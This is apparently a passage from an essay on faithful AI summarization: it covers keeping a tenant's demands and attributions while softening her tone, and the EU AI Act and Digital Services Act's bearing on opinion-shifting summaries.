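When a writer asks for a summary of her own draft, "your draft says" is enough attribution, and the summary can omit even that if it will appear under her name. Comments are more welcome here than in the other cases because she can still change the text.

Finally, a user asks for a neutral digest of the tenant's op-ed. He is entitled to one, but "neutral" is ambiguous. He may want calm wording, or he may want a balanced account of the dispute, which would require sources other than the op-ed. If the model assumes that he wants calm wording, it should make that clear:

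> A tenant calls for the immediate resignation of the directors of Larch Homes. She says they knew about mould in Fenner Court for two winters and responded only with a leaflet about opening windows.
>
> *Comment: this digest leaves out the strong language of the original.*

The digest drops the word "cowards" but keeps the demand and the accusation, each with its attribution. A request for neutral wording doesn't allow the model to change "resign" to "take responsibility". The comment matters most when the user forwards the digest to people who don't know what he asked for. Readers of a browser summary also need the comment if the browser company, rather than the reader, asked for neutral wording.

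### Does European law require any of this?

The answer is probably no, judging by the legal analysis of Tsirtsis and colleagues. They consider how the European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act apply to models that shift the opinions in people's posts, and most of their reasoning carries over to summaries.

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their tests and tell companies that use the models about the models' limitations. It is unclear whether they must test for shifts in opinion. Developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", but Tsirtsis and colleagues think a biased edit is unlikely to count as one. Stricter rules apply to systems intended to influence elections, but that is not the stated purpose of a writing or summarizing tool.

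The Act also requires a disclosure on some AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Readers would learn from the disclosure that AI wrote a summary, but not that the summary makes the author sound less angry than she was.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users to investigate and mitigate risks to free expression, civic discourse and elections. Shifts in opinion might count as such a risk, but Tsirtsis and colleagues think more research is needed to establish the harm, and they doubt the law will be enforced effectively. A browser is neither a social platform nor a search engine, so the law may not cover its summary button.

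Their paper describes the AI Act as not yet in force, which is out of date. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It could now ask a developer how its model summarizes political texts, but the rules don't clearly require the developer to have checked.
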